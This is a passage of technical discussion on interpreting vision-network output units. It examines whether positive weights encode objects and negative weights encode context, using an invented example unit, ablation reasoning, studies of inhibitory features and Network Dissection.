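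Without the positive weights, any image with $n(x) = 0$ gives the maximum activation. That image might be blank or show a dog that excites none of the remaining inputs, so the visualisation depends on the starting image and the generator. Without the negative weights, the activation is $b + p(x)$, and the inputs with positive weights still raise it.

This asymmetry would appear even if the positive weights carried backgrounds, because the intact visualisation would then show a background and the ablation would remove it. Full ablation tends to remove whatever the positive weights had put in a visualisation. The intact images already showed that this content was an object, and the ablation adds little evidence for that.

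The comparison is easier to see with an invented unit that has a bias of 1, positive weights of 6, 3 and 1, and negative weights of −7 and −3, so the weights of each sign add up to 10 in magnitude. In this example, an image can set every input freely, either between 0 and 1 (rectified) or between −1 and 1 (the range of tanh).

| Weights left in place | Highest activation, rectified inputs | Highest activation, tanh inputs |
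|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 21 |
| Positive only | 11 | 11 |
| Negative only | 1 | 11 |

With tanh, a negative weight raises the activation when its input is negative, so the search can still find features that raise the activation after either ablation. The difference between ablating positive and negative weights should therefore disappear in networks without rectification, and Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce report that it does.

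Their result supports the derivation but does not rule out their own interpretation. Rectification may make training sort objects and context by sign, so that the sorting never happens without it. Alternatively, the sorting may be weak everywhere, and rectification may only make one ablation look more destructive. Both accounts predict that the effect vanishes with tanh.

After partial ablation, the search can still find an image that activates the unit. In the invented unit, suppose the weight of 6 comes from a channel for dogs' heads, the 3 from fur and the 1 from collars. With the 6 removed, an image of fur and a collar can still reach an activation of 5. The detector score falls, and this time the drop shows that the remaining weights respond to texture and accessories.

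If objects disappear when only 30 per cent of the positive weight has been removed, the remaining 70 per cent is not enough to produce an object. Such an early drop would suggest that a few strong positive weights carry the object and the rest do something else, which is a narrower claim than "positive weights carry objects". Each score should be reported with the activation reached, to show how much activation the search could still produce with the remaining weights.

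The bound also has a counterpart in trained networks. *Denoising autoencoder with modulated lateral connections learns invariant representations of natural images* (2014) examined a network with rectified units that learns to remove noise from pictures. The paper reports that the most invariant units, those whose responses changed least when the picture varied in irrelevant ways, tended to have only negative weights. Such a unit is most active when its inputs are inactive, so its visualisation could look empty. It would still carry information, because its activity falls whenever one of its input features appears.

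### What the negative weights respond to

A fairer test of the negative weights is to maximise $n(x)$ itself, rather than remove the positive weights and maximise $b - n(x)$. Both $p$ and $n$ are sums of rectified inputs with positive multipliers, so neither has a built-in disadvantage. If the negative weights encode context, images that maximise $n$ should show backgrounds and get low detector scores, while images that maximise $p$ should show objects.

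Negative weights could also encode other objects, not just backgrounds. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* gives the example of a banana unit that must not respond to a duck's bill. A negative weight from a duck channel would prevent that response. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, propose that inhibition generally makes features more selective in this way. They report support from experiments that disabled inhibitory connections, although their abstract gives no figures.

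Images that maximise $n$ may be hard to interpret. A unit for one of 1,000 classes could receive negative weights from channels for hundreds of other objects, and a mixture of those objects might look like a texture. A detector would give that image a low score, which would seem to confirm that negative weights carry context even though the channels represent objects. Visualising the strongest negatively weighted channels one at a time would guard against this error.

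*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* describes a related difficulty. In the first layer of Inception-V1, the photographs that inhibit a unit most are roughly colour-reversed versions of those that excite it. People could learn to predict one set from the other in that layer, but not in later ones. Strongly inhibiting images have another drawback for hidden units, because rectification turns both −1 and −50 into zero, so the network cannot use the difference. This is less of a problem for output units, which keep their negative values.

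It proposes studying images that excite and inhibit a unit at once. The researchers multiply each input's activation by the gradient of the unit with respect to that input, then add up the positive and negative results separately. For an output unit that takes its input directly from the previous layer, these totals are $p(x)$ and $n(x)$. The researchers select photographs for which both totals are large and nearly cancel. In these photographs, the unit's negative weights suppress a response it would otherwise have.

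The method can also show where in a photograph the excitation and inhibition come from. For a unit that detects curves, some photographs had an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another, while in others both influences came from the same spot. These locations can be used to test the signed-weights claim directly. Most of $n(x)$ should come from outside the object if negative weights carry context, whereas much of it should come from the object itself if they separate bananas from duck bills.

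A large $n$ doesn't always mean that the image contains something that should inhibit the unit. When a network represents more features than it has units, features share units and interfere with one another. Negative weights may then only cancel the excitation caused by this interference. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* warns that this can look the same as meaningful inhibition.

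Recordings from monkeys give some reason to expect structure on the inhibitory side. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes networks trained to predict the firing of V4 neurons. Images made to minimise the predicted firing showed structured features, as did images made to maximise it. In IT, *Temporal and Geometric Signatures of Excitatory and Inhibitory Population Codes* (2026) classified 124 neurons as excitatory and 37 as inhibitory by the shape of their electrical signals. The inhibitory neurons responded about 15 milliseconds earlier and more reliably, and their responses distinguished types of object, so at least in IT, inhibitory neurons carry more than background. The comparison with negative weights is loose, because an inhibitory neuron may respond to an object and thereby suppress something else.

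### Evidence from photographs

Whether or not a detector finds an object in a visualisation, several claims about the network remain open. They need different evidence, most of it from real photographs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The unit responds to this object in ordinary photographs | Strongly activating photographs, then the same photographs with the object or the background removed |
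| A hidden channel represents an object or a background | Network Dissection, described below |
| Positive weights carry objects and negative weights carry context | $p$ and $n$ measured separately for objects and backgrounds |
| The network needs these weights to recognise objects | Accuracy after the ablation |
| A hidden layer has lost the information | Failure of a new classifier trained on that layer's activations |

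Studying ablations of the output layer with photographs takes little compute. These ablations don't change the activations of the last hidden layer, so researchers can compute those activations once for a large collection and then recalculate any ablated unit's response with a single multiplication. This gives the photographs that activate the ablated unit most, without a search or a generator. A detector can score those photographs under the conditions it was trained for. The collection should include many scenes without a main object, because almost any selection from ImageNet would contain objects.

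To separate objects from backgrounds, researchers can use photographs in which people have outlined the objects, such as those in PASCAL VOC. They measure the positive input $p$ and the negative input $n$ for the full photograph, the object alone and the background alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dog unit has $p = 20$ and $n = 6$ for a photograph of a dog on a lawn. If the dog alone gives $p = 18$ and $n = 2$, and the lawn alone gives $p = 3$ and $n = 5$, the dog supplies most of the positive input and the lawn most of the negative input, as the signed-weights account predicts. If the dog alone gave $n = 5$, the negative weights would be responding mainly to the dog. The areas left blank by removing the object or background may themselves excite some channels, so the test should use several kinds of filler.

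Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, describe Network Dissection, which tests hidden channels on photographs whose pixels carry labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials and textures. For channel $k$, the method marks the pixels $M_k(x)$ where the channel's activation is in the top 0.5 per cent for the whole collection. It then compares them with the pixels $L_c(x)$ that people labelled as concept $c$:

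$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the intersection over union between the channel's high-activation regions and the concept's labelled regions exceeds 0.04. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, 49 channels qualified as object detectors, covering 21 objects. Researchers could check whether channels with mostly positive outgoing weights match objects and those with mostly negative ones match backgrounds.

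The threshold needs care in such a test because large regions are harder to match well enough to pass it. If a background covered 15 per cent of all pixels, a channel whose marked pixels all lay inside it would reach an IoU of only about 0.5/15, or 0.033, and would fail, so the method could miss background channels. Marking a larger share of pixels would reduce the problem.

Zhou and colleagues came close to testing the signed-weights claim. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of dissected networks and identified the channels with the largest weights for each class. For "walking the dog", the top three were two dog channels and a person channel. For "picnic area", they were channels for plants, grass and fences. In a scene classifier, channels for what an ImageNet study would call background can therefore have strong positive weights.

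This suggests that positive weights carry evidence for the class, and appear to encode objects because ImageNet's classes are mostly objects. Repeating the signed-weights ablation on a network trained to recognise scenes would test this. If removing positive weights there destroyed grass and sky, the split between object and background would be due to the training labels rather than the sign of the weights. Looking up the most negative weights in the same way would show whether they come from backgrounds or rival classes.

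Classification accuracy shows whether the negative weights matter for recognition. Removing the positive weights from only one output unit is uninformative, because its activation falls below those of the other units and the network almost never chooses that class. Researchers should remove them from all 1,000 output units and refit the biases, so that no class is favoured merely because its remaining weights are small. They can then assign each photograph to the class with the highest value of $b - n(x)$. Guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. If accuracy were far higher than that, the negative weights would carry information that distinguishes between objects, even if a detector found no object in any of the visualisations.
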